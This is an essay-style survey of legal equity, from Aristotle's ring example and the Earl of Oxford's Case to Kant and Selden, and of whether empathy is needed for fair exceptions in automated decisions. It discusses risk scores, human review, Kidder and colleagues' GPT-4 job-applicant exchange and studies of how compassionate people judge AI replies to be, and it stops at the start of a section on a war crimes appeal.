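# Empathy, legal equity and human involvement in automated decisions

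## What legal equity is and where empathy comes into it

Legal equity is the power to depart from a general rule when applying the rule to a particular person would be unjust. Aristotle gave the classic account of it, English chancellors later built a court around it, and most modern legal systems keep some version, for instance in the clauses that let a benefits official waive a repayment. ("Equity" can also mean equality between social groups, or a shareholder's stake in a company. Those are different ideas.)

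Governments, courts and companies now use software to make or largely settle many decisions about individual people. A common complaint is that software applies its rules without regard to the person concerned. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, cites a 2019 lecture by Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, on the popular picture of AI as an "infernal machine". People who hold that picture fear that an AI judge would escape democratic control, apply the law rigidly even where that causes injustice, and ignore pleas for mercy. Critics often blame the rigidity on a lack of empathy, and the usual remedy is to keep a human involved. But a tired official who approves whatever appears on the screen brings no more empathy to a case than the software did, and it is not obvious that fair exceptions depend on empathy.

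### Why general rules misfire

In Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, in a chapter titled *Of equity*, Aristotle argues that equity is a kind of justice, and is better only than justice according to law. He is responding to the puzzle that people praise what is equitable as if it were better than what is just, yet if the two differ, it seems that one of them cannot be good.

Legal justice falls short because laws have to be written in general terms, and on some matters no general statement is correct. The legislator therefore writes a rule that is right for most cases, knowing it will not be right for all. Aristotle does not consider this a mistake in the law or by the legislator, because human conduct varies too much for any formula. When an exception arises, it is right to fill the gap as the legislator would if he were present, and as he would have written the law had he thought of the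 case. Aristotle compares this to the lead ruler that masons on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of each stone.

A judge applying equity therefore asks what the lawmaker, whose purpose is known, would have said about facts they did not foresee, rather than what the judge personally considers fair. Equity in this sense also assumes that the law is a decent one. A law that harms nearly everyone it applies to needs repeal, and exceptions will not fix it.

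Aristotle gives an example in his *Rhetoric*, a treatise on persuasive speech. A city wants to punish wounding with a weapon (the Greek word is "iron"). Aristotle remarks that a lifetime would be too short to list every size and kind of weapon, so the drafters use general terms. Then a man wearing a ring raises his hand against another man, or hits him. On a literal reading of the law, he has struck with iron and is guilty of the more serious crime.

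Aristotle leaves the reader to work out the next step. The lawgiver singled out iron because swords and knives maim and kill in a way that fists do not. If asked about the ring, he would have said that he never had it in mind, and he would have added words to the law to exclude it. An equitable judge reads the law as if those words were there and finds the man innocent of wounding with iron, though the man presumably still has to answer for the blow. If he had filed his ring to a point before the fight, he would fall under the purpose of the law as well as its wording, and the judge would have nothing to correct.

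The reverse case is a man who beats somebody with a wooden club, which the law's purpose covers even though its wording mentions only iron. Most interpreters think Aristotelian equity can only soften the written law, but Könczöl (2024) argues that it can also favour the claimant, citing a court speech by the Athenian orator Hyperides and the teaching of the later Greek schools of rhetoric. Modern criminal courts would not stretch a statute to convict the man with the club, but the point matters a good deal outside criminal law, where a person who misses a benefit on a technicality needs the rule to apply beyond its wording.

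Aristotle also distinguishes between misfortunes, errors of judgement and crimes. A misfortune is a harmful act with results nobody would have expected. An error of judgement has results the person might have expected, but doesn't come from bad character. A crime has foreseeable results and does come from bad character. Any system for detecting fraud has to deal with this distinction, even though a claimant who misreads a question and one who lies may hand in identical forms.

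### How Chancery made equity an institution

In medieval England, people who could not get justice from the ordinary courts petitioned the king. The king's chief minister, the Lord Chancellor, eventually began hearing their cases in his own court, the Chancery. Many early chancellors were bishops, and the chancellor was called the keeper of the monarch's conscience.

The decisive quarrel with the ordinary courts came in 1615, over land in London. An Act of 1571 voided any transfer of college land for longer than twenty-one years or three lifetimes. Magdalene College, Cambridge, nevertheless sold a plot to Queen Elizabeth, who passed it to a merchant. Those involved seem to have assumed that the Act did not cover a sale through the Crown. The Earl of Oxford bought the land in 1580 and built 130 houses on it. Years later a new Master of the college treated the sale as void and leased part of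 the property to someone else. Chief Justice Coke held that he was entitled to, because Parliament had passed the Act to protect places of learning and the Crown was not exempt from it.

The earl's heir went to Chancery, and Lord Chancellor Ellesmere forbade the college's side to enforce the judgment it had won. In the law report digested in *The Earl of Oxford's Case In Chancery*, he explains that people's actions are too varied for any general law to fit them all, which is Aristotle's argument almost word for word. He also argues, as Aristotle did not, that the Chancellor's office was to correct consciences, and that he would set a judgment aside for the "hard conscience of the party" even if the judgment contained no legal error.

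These are separate grounds, and Hudson's *Conscience as the Organising Concept of Equity* treats them as the two roots of the English system. Aristotle's judge corrects a rule that did not foresee the case. Ellesmere left the rule and the judgment in place but stopped a person from taking unfair advantage of them. He did not need to show that the Parliament of 1571 would have spared the earl's houses, and perhaps it would not have. The second idea also appears faintly in Aristotle, whose equitable man takes less than his due even when the law is on his side.

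King James I, on the advice of Francis Bacon among others, ruled that equity should prevail where it conflicted with the common law. Chancellors had by then begun to consult earlier decisions, and over the next two centuries Chancery's exceptions became a body of rules with their own precedents. Statutes of 1873 and 1875 merged Chancery with the common law courts. In the collection *Equity and Administration*, a chapter that discusses R. Walker's *Equity and Human Rights* argues that a separate body of equity has become less necessary since then, because the common law now includes values of justice and judges can correct it.

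Equity survives under several other names. In contract and property law, judges refuse to uphold conduct they find unconscionable. For example, a landowner who lets a relative work the farm for years on a promise of inheriting it may not be free to change his mind. Under the principle of proportionality, which courts apply in much of Europe and beyond, a public authority must not burden a person out of proportion to what the measure achieves. A hardship clause lets an official depart from a rule when its effect would be disproportionately harsh. The Dutch childcare benefits affair showed how much it can matter whether officials have one. Criminal law defines offences in the abstract and leaves the judge some room to fit the sentence to the offender. These modern forms mostly differ from Ellesmere's in that legislators or higher courts have authorised the departure beforehand, so citizens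 can know that exceptions exist even if nobody can predict who will get one.

### Mercy and discretion

People often confuse equity with mercy, partly because Aristotle, in the *Rhetoric*, tells the equitable judge to forgive human weakness. Tasioulas (2003), in *Mercy*, distinguishes equity, which is justice fitted to the particular case, from mercy, which is a form of charity towards wrongdoers. Mercy justifies punishing them less than they deserve, even after the judge has considered every detail in working out what they deserve. The man with the ring has a claim in equity. A man who deliberately attacks someone with a sword has no such claim, but he may have grounds for mercy if he grew up in terrible deprivation or sincerely repents.

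Mercy is the harder of the two to defend. If mercy departs from justice, a merciful judge seems to act unjustly. The philosopher Ross Harrison objects that mercy amounts to treating identical cases differently. Tasioulas replies that mercy need not be arbitrary, because it has grounds, such as upbringing and repentance, which recur from case to case and which a judge can state. Ransome (2008), in *Above the Sceptred Sway*, finds several attempts to reconcile mercy with justice unsuccessful and would defend mercy as a virtue outside the law. A lecture by the law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez, summarised in UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that mercy will be far harder to automate than justice because nobody deserves it and legal rules cannot fully explain it. If mercy does have recurring grounds, as Tasioulas holds, the difference in difficulty may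 be smaller than the lecture suggests. But if those grounds permit leniency without requiring it, two similar offenders could properly receive different sentences, and it is hard to say what a programmer should aim for.

Most people who ask an agency for an exception are asking for equity, because they claim that the rule does not fit their case. This is a claim about justice, and an official who hears it as a plea for mercy mistakes it for a request for a favour.

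Discretion is the legal power to choose between permitted outcomes, including departing from the usual one. Having that power does not imply any particular reason for the choice. Tasioulas lists bribes, deference, crowded prisons and labour shortages in distant colonies among the reasons officials have let offenders off. Those officials exercised discretion, but not equity or mercy. Conversely, an official may see that a rule is causing an injustice but have no power to do anything about it.

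### The Chancellor's foot and the dumb goddess

John Selden, a lawyer of the generation after Ellesmere, made the best-known attack on equity in the passage of his table talk headed *Equity*. He says that law gives people a measure, so they know what to rely on, whereas equity depends on the conscience of whoever is Chancellor. He compares this to making the Chancellor's foot the standard of length, when one Chancellor has a long foot and the next a short one. Coke had made a similar complaint, contrasting the straight measuring rod of the law with the crooked cord of discretion.

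Kant raises a more searching objection in *The Science of Right*. A servant agrees to work for a year at a fixed wage. The coinage loses value during the year, and the employer pays the agreed number of coins. Kant accepts that the servant has a real grievance and is appealing to a right, not begging for kindness. But the contract has no term about depreciation, so although a judge can see that the servant has lost by the bargain, he has no definite basis for working out what the employer owes. Kant therefore calls equity a "dumb goddess" and a court of equity a contradiction, and says the complaint belongs before the court of conscience. His one exception is that a judge may consider equity where his own rights are at stake, as when the Crown chooses to compensate people who suffered losses in its service. An agency that waives a debt owed to itself arguably falls within this exception.

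The standard reply to both men is that a judge who departs from a rule must give reasons, which other people can check. Aristotle's test gives those reasons a structure, because the judge must state the rule's purpose and identify the fact to which that purpose does not extend. Hudson defends conscience in a similar way, arguing that a court that calls conduct unconscionable is measuring the defendant against an objective standard. He says the word needs a prior definition no more than "reasonable" does, which courts apply every day. He also observes that Coke's straight rod is useless for measuring anything that is not straight.

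This answers Selden better than it answers Kant. Published reasons and precedents reduce the differences between judges but do not eliminate them. Kant's difficulty about amounts remains wherever a contract or statute does not set the amount, and courts have to estimate it. Also, a reason that justifies an exception for one person justifies it for everyone in the same position, so exceptions that come with reasons tend to become rules, as they did in Chancery, and the new rules then fail in some cases too.

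### What empathy is, and whether equity needs it

Empathy means understanding a person's situation from that person's point of view, and most definitions also include some shared feeling. Psychologists commonly distinguish shared feeling, in which the observer feels something similar to another person's fear or shame, from perspective-taking, which is working out how things look to the other person given what they know and want. Empathy also requires the observer to keep their own feelings and outlook separate from the other person's. An observer who loses track of whose distress it is just becomes distressed, and one who overlooks the difference in outlook imagines what they themselves would want. People disagree about whether perspective-taking without any feeling counts as empathy, since a good confidence trickster is also skilled at it.

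One view holds that equity needs empathy because a decision-maker cannot otherwise see the particulars of a case. The *Rhetoric* tells the equitable judge to weigh intentions over acts, the whole story over single details, and what a person has usually been over what they are now. Little of that appears on a form, so to tell a lie from a mistake, somebody has to work out how the person answering understood the question. Tasioulas opens his chapter on AI judges with a passage from Plato's *Laws* that makes a similar point about medicine. In it, the doctors who treat slaves prescribe without listening, while the doctor who treats free citizens questions patients and their friends and learns from them. On this view, a case is usually exceptional because of a fact that nobody thought to ask about. Feeling may also help, since unease at a harsh result is often the first sign that a rule has gone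 wrong.

The opposing view is that equity needs only attention to the relevant facts. On this view, a judge deciding the ring case must know what was on the man's hand and what the law was for. Fellow feeling with the man adds nothing, and the person he hit has a point of view too. Judges also sympathise more easily with people who resemble them or tell their story well, so decisions would again vary with the judge, like the Chancellor's foot. Selden raised a similar worry with the example of a prisoner who asks the judge whether he would like to be hanged in the prisoner's place. The judge admits that he would not, and the prisoner tells him to do as he would be done by. Selden answers that the judge must do what both of them have publicly agreed to, which is the law.

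A defender of empathy can say that the prisoner has misdescribed it, because taking his perspective does not mean adopting his wishes. That seems right, but then perspective-taking supplies information, and the purpose of the rule or the demands of justice determine the outcome. If information is all it supplies, another source might do as well. The law professor Eugene Volokh, whom Tasioulas discusses, would evaluate an AI judge by its output, not its method, and would accept it if its opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers as well as human judges' opinions do. Others hold that the method of judging matters in itself, and their argument relies on the case of a rejected job applicant.

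Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can list the relevant facts in advance. If they can, a system that collects those facts and weighs them properly could be equitable without feeling anything. If the decisive fact tends to come out only when someone hears the person's whole story, the system must at least be able to follow that story and recognise what is unusual in it. Whether that ability amounts to empathy, and whether software can have it, are further questions.

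### Kinds of automated decision, and where the person sits

Automated decisions come in three main kinds, and they run into Aristotle's problem in different ways.

The oldest automated decision systems use coded rules. A programmer turns a statute or a policy into conditions, such as stopping a payment when declared income passes a threshold, and the program applies them to whatever is in its data fields. Every file with the same entries gets the same result. This is the general rule in its purest form, but it loses the chance that a clerk applying the rule by hand would notice an odd case. Programmers can write exceptions into the code, but only for cases they foresee.

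A risk score estimates how likely a person is to do something, based on records of other people. Developers take past cases with known outcomes, such as whether the defendant returned to court, find which characteristics went with which outcome, and give each a weight. These weights are then used to score new defendants. If the score is well calibrated, 30 per cent means that about thirty in every hundred people with that score failed to return. Because the general rule comes from statistics rather than a lawgiver's words, a judge has no lawgiver's intention to consult. The equitable question becomes whether this person differs from the people in the records in some way the score leaves out. For example, a formula that counts missed hearings gives the same weight to three missed because the defendant was in hospital as to three missed for any other reason.

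Language models, such as GPT-5, are AI systems trained on text to produce text. An official can give one the entire file, including the claimant's own letter, and ask for a decision with reasons. Missing data fields are then much less of an obstacle, and the model can write a fluent case for making an exception. But it may respond more to how a story is told than to the facts in it, and the reasons it gives may not be what produced its answer. Tasioulas raises a related doubt about deep learning systems, whose internal parts do not correspond to the rules and principles a lawyer would weigh. These doubts are awkward for equity because the main defence against Selden was that judges give reasons.

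Agencies often combine these. A risk score picks out a file, a coded rule suspends the payment, and a language model drafts the letter.

A person can be involved in an automated decision at several points. Sometimes the person decides and the system only advises, as when a judge sees a risk score before ruling on bail. A decision that departs from the system's recommendation is an override. In other cases the system proposes an outcome and an official must approve it before it takes effect. How useful this approval is depends heavily on volume. An official who has to clear two hundred proposals in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. Or a person may be involved only on appeal, after the decision has taken effect. This is the closest match to Chancery, where the earl's heir went after losing under the ordinary law. Whoever hears an appeal can listen to the person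 affected and take time to consider their account. But only those who complain are heard, and their money may have stopped in the meantime.

Both advising and approving are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. People may also override a sound recommendation for poor reasons, so a high rate of overrides does not by itself show that anyone is doing equity.

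For these reasons lawyers and regulators ask for meaningful human involvement, which is review by a person with the authority, information and time to change the outcome. An auditor can check for these using job descriptions, case files and workloads. It is much harder to check whether the reviewer tried to see the case from the claimant's point of view, and the definition does not require this.

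## A rejected job applicant asks a language model for an exception

In *Empathy and the Right to Be an Exception*, Kidder, D'Cruz and Varshney (2024) asked GPT-4, the OpenAI language model then used in ChatGPT, whether an employer should reconsider a job candidate it had rejected because of a gap in her employment history. The candidate had explained that she took the time off to care for a terminally ill parent, and her résumé was otherwise appealing.

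GPT-4's first reply gave reasons for and against reconsidering the applicant. The reasons for were that looking at the person behind a résumé reflects well on an employer, and that caring for someone teaches resilience and time management. The reasons against were that her skills may have faded, that she may need flexible hours, and that the company has to treat applicants consistently. When the researchers pressed for a decision, its answer was that it would be prudent to lean towards reconsidering her.

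That is probably the right answer, and equitable reasoning supports it. Although a private employer is not a court, it faces the same kind of problem Aristotle described, in which someone asks for an exception to a general rule in a case the rule's author did not have in mind. Employers who screen out applicants with employment gaps presumably suspect that the candidate is unreliable, that other employers have already turned her down, or that her skills are rusty. Her explanation addresses the first two suspicions but not the third, because two years away from a fast-moving trade would leave her skills equally rusty whatever the reason. A careful employer would therefore withdraw the rejection and test her skills. GPT-4's reply contained most of this reasoning.

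The exchange is weak evidence about equity, though, because the prompt included no rival candidates, gave GPT-4 no reason to doubt the story, and described the rest of the résumé as good. Few people would have answered no. Kidder and colleagues admit that the treatment is general, and they are mainly interested in what would be missing even if a model handled much harder pleas well. They think the applicant is owed something that a correct answer might not give her.

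### The right to be an exception

The idea of what she is owed comes from *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022). Cen and Raghavan argue that a decision-maker should not presume that a data-driven rule, such as a risk score, fits a particular person, however accurate it is overall. The decision-maker may use the rule to inflict harm only after taking enough care to exclude the possibility that this person is an exception, and greater harm requires more care.

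Their main reason is that machine learning relies on averages. Developers typically choose the rule with the lowest average error and then report its accuracy, which is another average. If a screening tool is right about 95 of every 100 applicants, five get the wrong result, and the accuracy figure does not identify them. If the employer could identify those five in advance, it would correct the rule for them and would hardly need the tool.

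Cen and Raghavan list four ways in which exceptions arise. Some kinds of people are rare in the training data. Some rules are too simple for the pattern they are meant to capture. Developers may train a rule on one population and use it on another. And sometimes the decisive information is not in the data. For example, a computer science department that selects graduate students by undergraduate subject and grades misses people who learned the field at work. The job applicant is an exception of this fourth kind, because a tool that records the length of an employment gap but not its cause will treat carers like everyone else who was out of work.

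Wide use of the same software makes this worse. If one recruiter wrongly distrusts carers, the applicant loses one job, and the next recruiter may think differently. But if most employers in her trade buy it, she meets the same mistake at each of them.

The right has a precedent in American criminal law. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a sentencer must consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the offence before imposing death. Cen and Raghavan connect this to the idea that respecting people's dignity includes recognising what is particular about each of them. Because dignity alone is too vague to guide an engineer, they break the right down into three things a decision-maker must consider: individualisation, uncertainty and harm.

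A rule is more individualised the more relevant information it uses about the person. Adding information usually helps, but it can make predictions worse. A medical tool that predicts a patient's outcome from the most similar past patients finds fewer matches with each detail it adds. No amount of detail removes all uncertainty, because some of what determines the outcome has not happened yet. A student's results, for example, depend partly on whom she befriends after admission. Cen and Raghavan's extreme case is a newborn whom the state would confine for life because of a prediction that he will commit murder. Even a prediction that used every fact available at birth could be far too uncertain to justify that.

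The right doesn't let someone cancel a decision she dislikes by claiming to be an exception. If the decision-maker took due care, her right wasn't violated, even if the rule was wrong about her. The right can also be violated when nobody can show that the rule was wrong. A defendant denied bail can never prove that he would have come to court, but he can ask whether the judge had good enough grounds to apply the rule to him.

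Cen and Raghavan suggest enforcing the right through a procedure borrowed from US employment discrimination law. The claimant would show that the decision-maker had neglected harm, individualisation or uncertainty. The decision-maker could answer that doing better would take excessive resources or harm others disproportionately, and the claimant could reply by proposing a workable alternative. This would shift much of the burden of proof. In *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case, Eric Loomis argued that a secret risk score had infringed his right to an individualised sentence. He lost, partly because the court thought he could have denied or explained the information that went into the score. Cen and Raghavan object that he would have had to verify the training data to check the score properly.

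The right would probably mean that someone or something has to consider the job applicant's explanation properly before the rejection stands, but it would not entitle her to the job. None of the three factors mentions empathy. Cen and Raghavan remark that a human judge can consider unexpected information, such as a defendant having dependents, while most data-driven rules have fixed inputs. This is a fair objection to a risk score, but it is a poor objection to a language model because the model can read the applicant's letter. Kidder and colleagues therefore need a different argument to show that a language model falls short.

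### From a random draw to empathy

Kidder and colleagues begin their argument with a lender who decides on a loan by picking 0 (no) or 1 (yes) at random. An applicant with exceptional circumstances gets a 1, and the loan is the right decision. They argue that the lender has not honoured her right to be an exception. She was merely lucky, because her circumstances had no influence on the result. Cen and Raghavan use a coin flip similarly, to show that a rule can be right about someone and still be unfit to use on her. Kidder and colleagues conclude, more specifically, that the facts which excuse a person must play a causal role in the decision to excuse her.

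The example shows that a correct outcome is not enough. It doesn't show that the missing element was empathy, because many ways of deciding fall between a lottery and an empathetic judge. If GPT-4 would have answered differently had the applicant spent the two years surfing, then her reason affected the answer, as it could not in a lottery. Anyone can test this by changing the reason and asking again, but Kidder and colleagues report only one version.

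A single change would not settle it, though. Tasioulas describes an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very successfully, but researchers discovered that it was relying on the snow in the background. A language model might similarly give a more lenient answer whenever an applicant mentions a dying parent, even if the applicant's dates show that the gap began three years after the funeral. To find out whether the model is responding to the excuse or only to the sadness of the story, a tester would have to vary each while holding the other fixed.

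Kidder and colleagues connect responsiveness to empathy by comparing three ways of judging a person. Correlational prediction is based on how people with similar records behaved, such as a pattern that might show people with long employment gaps tend to leave their next job early. Theory-based assessment applies general beliefs about why people act as they do, such as that grief makes it hard to concentrate. In empathy, the judge uses their own mind to simulate how things look to this particular person, and Kidder and colleagues consider shared feeling a necessary part of this. A human judge can combine all three methods, but they argue that a language model has only correlation.

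They then claim that a judge can notice things through empathy that the other methods miss. Correlation and theory both fit the applicant into a pattern taken from other people, whereas an empathetic judge looks for what sets her apart and, by imagining her life, may notice an excuse that is not on paper. They had already argued in 2022 that this "empathy gap" was a reason to distrust AI assessments of whether a person is trustworthy, however much data the AI has about similar people.

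Kidder and colleagues' evidence about what models can do is now old. They cite Michal Kosinski, who in 2023 gave ten models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, standard tests of whether someone can predict that a person will act on a false belief. In one test, the model must predict what someone who has not looked inside a mislabelled container will think it holds. The best models did about as well as seven-year-old children. Tomer Ullman then made small changes, such as making the container transparent or the person unable to read, and a model still predicted that the label would fool them. Models have improved enormously since, so these failures are weak evidence about current ones. Kidder and colleagues expected such improvement, and they accept that nothing in principle prevents a language model from becoming better than people at working out what others think and feel.

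More importantly, they also concede that if the right to be an exception is only a right to make one's case and have its details weighed, a model able to handle a nuanced plea could honour it. Such a model might even be better than people at making applicants feel understood.

After these concessions, two claims remain. One is that empathy lets a recruiter gather evidence that a model cannot get. In the example given, however, the applicant supplied the decisive fact herself, and any competent reader could use it. A better example would be an applicant who writes only "family reasons" because the subject is painful. A recruiter might guess that there is more to it and ask. That guess is perspective-taking, and it might well save her application. But a form could ask everyone the same question, and a model could ask a follow-up. We would need experiments, not a definition of empathy, to find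 out whether models ask the right question as often as good recruiters do.

Kidder and colleagues also point out that a human judge can meet someone in person and doesn't have to rely on descriptions. That is true of an interview, but not of a recruiter working through three hundred applications or of most officials who handle benefit claims. The advantage seems to come from holding a hearing rather than from having a human decide.

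The other claim is that trying to see things from a person's point of view is a way of respecting her. Kidder and colleagues think this matters even when it does not improve the decision, and they write that accuracy, "though crucial, is not a substitute for respect or for care." The contrast seems too strong for some cases. Suppose a recruiter feels nothing when he reads the applicant's letter, but he reads it twice, checks the dates, thinks about what the rule on gaps is for, and withdraws the rejection. He does not seem to have wronged her. If he has not, the right does not require shared feeling, and careful attention to her reasons is enough.

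A defender could reply that the cold recruiter still took trouble over her, while a model takes no trouble over anyone. That seems right, and such effort is probably the best candidate for what GPT-4's reply lacked, but its value is less clear. A recruiter may try sincerely to understand an applicant and still refuse her unjustly, and most applicants would presumably prefer the job to the effort. Kidder and colleagues leave open whether being judged with empathy is valuable in itself or only for its results, and they call for research on how much accuracy people would give up for it.

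### The case against empathy as a guide

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that empathy is a bad guide to moral decisions. He compares it to a spotlight, which lights whoever it points at and leaves everyone else in the dark. We tend to empathize with people who are close to us, similar to us, or easy to like. One suffering child whose name and face we know may move us more than a thousand we know only as a number.

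Kidder and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that group loyalties shape whom people empathise with, that empathy can lead a judge to excuse too much, and that people often avoid it because it is hard work. But they argue that a judge assessing one individual's character needs a spotlight on that individual.

This works better for some decisions than for others. When an official decides whether to waive a repayment, nobody else's claim may be directly at stake. In hiring, the employer has one post, and if the carer gets it, another candidate loses it. He may have a gap too, for equally good reasons, but he may never have thought to write in about it, or may have written badly. A recruiter who empathises with the person whose letter is on the desk does not extend that empathy to him.

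Professional judges also seem prone to this. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, cites experiments by Andrew Wistrich and colleagues (2015) which found that judges' feelings about the people before them often affected their decisions in ways the law did not allow. Volokh suggests that an AI judge might avoid some prejudices, such as favoring litigants with sympathetic but legally irrelevant life stories. In equity, however, a life story is sometimes what makes a case exceptional, and feeling moved does not help a judge distinguish the relevant parts of the story from the merely moving ones.

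None of this makes a language model impartial. GPT-4 also received only one side's account, and it was trained on text by people who are partial in the ways Bloom describes. Someone would have to check whether it favours applicants who write well.

### Whether the method of judging matters

Kidder and colleagues' argument depends on the claim that how a decision is made matters apart from its result. Volokh denies this. He would accept an AI judge whose opinions persuaded a panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, who did not know which opinions came from the AI system. The panel would assess persuasiveness rather than correctness because experts disagree about which results are correct, but each evaluator knows whether an opinion has convinced them.

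Volokh imagines two AI judges. Hal's programmers have given it the rules of law and instructions for applying them. Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the precedents, which is nothing like following a rule. Volokh thinks we should prefer Robby if its opinions persuade the panel more often than Hal's. The British legal scholar Richard Susskind, whom Tasioulas quotes, similarly warns against the "AI fallacy" of assuming that machines can do people's work only by copying how people do it.

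The lottery is less of a problem for this view than it first appears, because over a hundred cases the panel would notice a lender who draws lots, even though some of the outcomes would be right. Volokh can therefore agree that one correct outcome proves little and still treat a long record of well-argued outcomes as strong evidence.

A more serious problem is that exceptions are rare. Suppose the panel reviews a thousand cases, of which ten call for a departure from the rule. An AI judge that never departs from a rule could still decide 990 correctly, and might well outperform a human judge who makes twenty careless mistakes in the other cases. Cen and Raghavan's complaint about averages applies here too. The panel could test the exceptional cases separately, but it would have to know which cases those were. It would also need the whole file, because a persuasive opinion can leave out a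 fact that would have changed the reader's mind. Volokh's proposed test for AI systems that find facts is a partial answer, because it would use cases where the organisers already know the truth. He notes that nobody yet knows whether programmers can code for equitable correction, and says that software that fails his test in some area of law is not ready for use in that area.

Tasioulas thinks that Volokh's approach would leave something out even if the results were excellent. A judge who applies the law properly reaches a decision because the law supports it, but an AI judge may produce its decision and its reasons separately, so that the reasons have no influence on the decision. Volokh acknowledges this, and asks only that an AI judge give reasons supporting its decision, not that it explain how it got there. He adds that human judges are not so different, and many judicial opinions do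 read like justifications found afterwards. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues against AI judges on similar grounds to Tasioulas. Even a perfect prediction of what a good judge would decide does not rest on the kind of rationale that a valid judgment needs if the prediction comes from correlations in the wording of legal texts.

If the stated reason for rejecting the applicant is the real one, a good answer to it should change the result. But if the employer's system produces the reason after rejecting her, she may refute it completely and get the same rejection with a new explanation.

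Tasioulas also values what he calls answerability. A human judge commits to a decision, and the person who loses can hold the judge to it. Losing litigants often value this even when they think the judge was wrong, and he takes that as a sign that its value doesn't depend on good results. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that the offenders she has worked with would prefer a human judge to an algorithm that made fewer errors. Somebody is answerable for choosing and designing an AI system, but Tasioulas thinks that answering for a system that will make thousands of unforeseen decisions is different from answering for a particular decision about a particular person.

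Tasioulas does not claim that these points are decisive. He accepts that he is describing judges at their best, and that better results could outweigh the loss in some areas of law. Human judging can produce dreadful results. In the US asylum system, which assigns applications to judges at random, one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and his co-authors call such unwanted variation "noise", and recommend algorithms partly because they would give identical cases identical answers. Tasioulas replies that letting judges depart from rules does not create noise if there are real reasons for the departures and the judges reliably recognise them. The asylum figures suggest that the second condition often fails.

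An argument about appeal judges may also apply only partly to hiring. Many employers send rejected candidates a standard, unsigned email that gives no reasons. An applicant who gets one from a human recruiter has neither an explanation nor a person she can hold to it. A model that replied to her letter point by point would at least appear to give her an explanation.

### Judges who could themselves be judged

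Another argument for human judges depends on their position rather than on how they think. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that people who judge others in a liberal democracy should be open to judgment under the same process, which they call role-reversibility. Their model is the criminal jury, whose members could one day be defendants. A juror who convicts is applying constraints that citizens have imposed on themselves, even though someone else must answer to them this time. An AI judge doesn't meet this condition because it can't be tried and sent to prison.

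They maintain that role-reversibility would matter even if it did not improve accuracy, so more accurate AI would not resolve their objection. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, reviewing their article for Jotwell, ties the argument more closely to empathy. He thinks people are owed a hearing before someone who can feel what a prison term or the loss of benefits would be like. He also warns against a system in which people only collect information for a machine that decides, because whoever hears a case should decide it.

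However, role-reversibility and empathy can exist without each other. A rich judge is subject to the same benefit fraud law as a poor claimant but may have no idea what it is like to need the money. Someone who used to be poor may understand that need perfectly well, even with no risk of being poor again. Being subject to a rule therefore gives a judge a reason to take it seriously, but doesn't guarantee that the judge will understand the claimant or make a fair exception.

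In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) objects more generally that role-reversibility is a means to other ends and may be necessary only while judges are human. If part of its purpose is to stop a ruling class from imposing burdens it will never bear, an AI judge with no interests of its own might not pose that danger. But the people who control the AI judge could, and they may never appear in the courts that use it.

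In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) take the argument further and claim that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Even if they are right, this doesn't help the job applicant much, because she is asking for equity, not mercy. Their democratic argument doesn't obviously apply to her case either, since a private employer doesn't decide in the name of its applicants. It better fits a benefits agency or a court.

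### Experiments on machine empathy

GPT-4's reply to the job applicant's case was compassionate in tone, and people respond to that tone. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova et al., 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants, who read short accounts of someone's good or bad experience and rated how compassionate the replies from an AI system and from people were. The AI replies scored higher than both those of selected ordinary people and those of trained crisis responders, even when participants were told who had written each reply.

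The raters in these experiments were bystanders. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 participants who were seeking support for themselves. Participants described an emotional situation of their own and received an AI-written reply. The researchers told some of them that a person had written it and others that it came from AI. Those who believed it came from a person found it more empathic and supportive. The gap was mostly due to replies that expressed shared feeling and care, which people doubt a machine can offer sincerely.

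The two findings are compatible, because an AI system may write the better message and recipients may still value it less once they learn that an AI system wrote it. Rubin's result also gives some support to Kidder and colleagues, because it shows that people value something about human attention beyond the words themselves. But it does not show that they are right to value it, and participants who wanted comfort may have different priorities from an applicant who wants a decision reversed.

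Neither set of experiments measured whether anyone made a fair exception. The writers of the replies had no rule to apply, no power to make exceptions, and no one else's interests to protect. In that situation, the kindest reply is usually the best one. In a real decision, a reply can be kind even though the outcome is unfair. An employer's system could send the carer two warm paragraphs about her loss and still reject her under the same rule. It would be fairer to send her a curt email that accepted her explanation for the gap and offered her an interview.

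Comforting text may do harm if it persuades people that someone has considered their case when nobody has. An applicant who feels heard is perhaps less likely to complain, and in many systems only a complaint gets a human to look at the file. Giving a model pairs of applications that differ in one respect would provide better evidence. In one pair, the carer's gap would match the dates of her parent's illness in only one file. In another, both applicants would have the same excuse, but one would explain it movingly and the other in a single clumsy sentence. An equitable decision-maker should treat the applications in the first pair differently and those in the second alike.

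## Language models decide cases that were given to real judges

Researchers can test both people and machines by changing one fact in a case file and seeing whether the decision changes. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, did this with US federal judges, who responded to the defendant's character but not detectably to precedent. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which responded to precedent but not to the defendant's character. They think this counts in the judges' favour, because someone who can depart from a rule can avoid a bad result. But showing that the judges were doing equity is much harder than showing that they differed from the model.

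### A war crimes appeal with two defendants

Spamann and Klöhn adapted a real case from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Each judge had 55 minutes to read the materials, decide whether to uphold the lower court's decision, and write short reasons. The briefs were fictitious and focused on one easily understood point of law.

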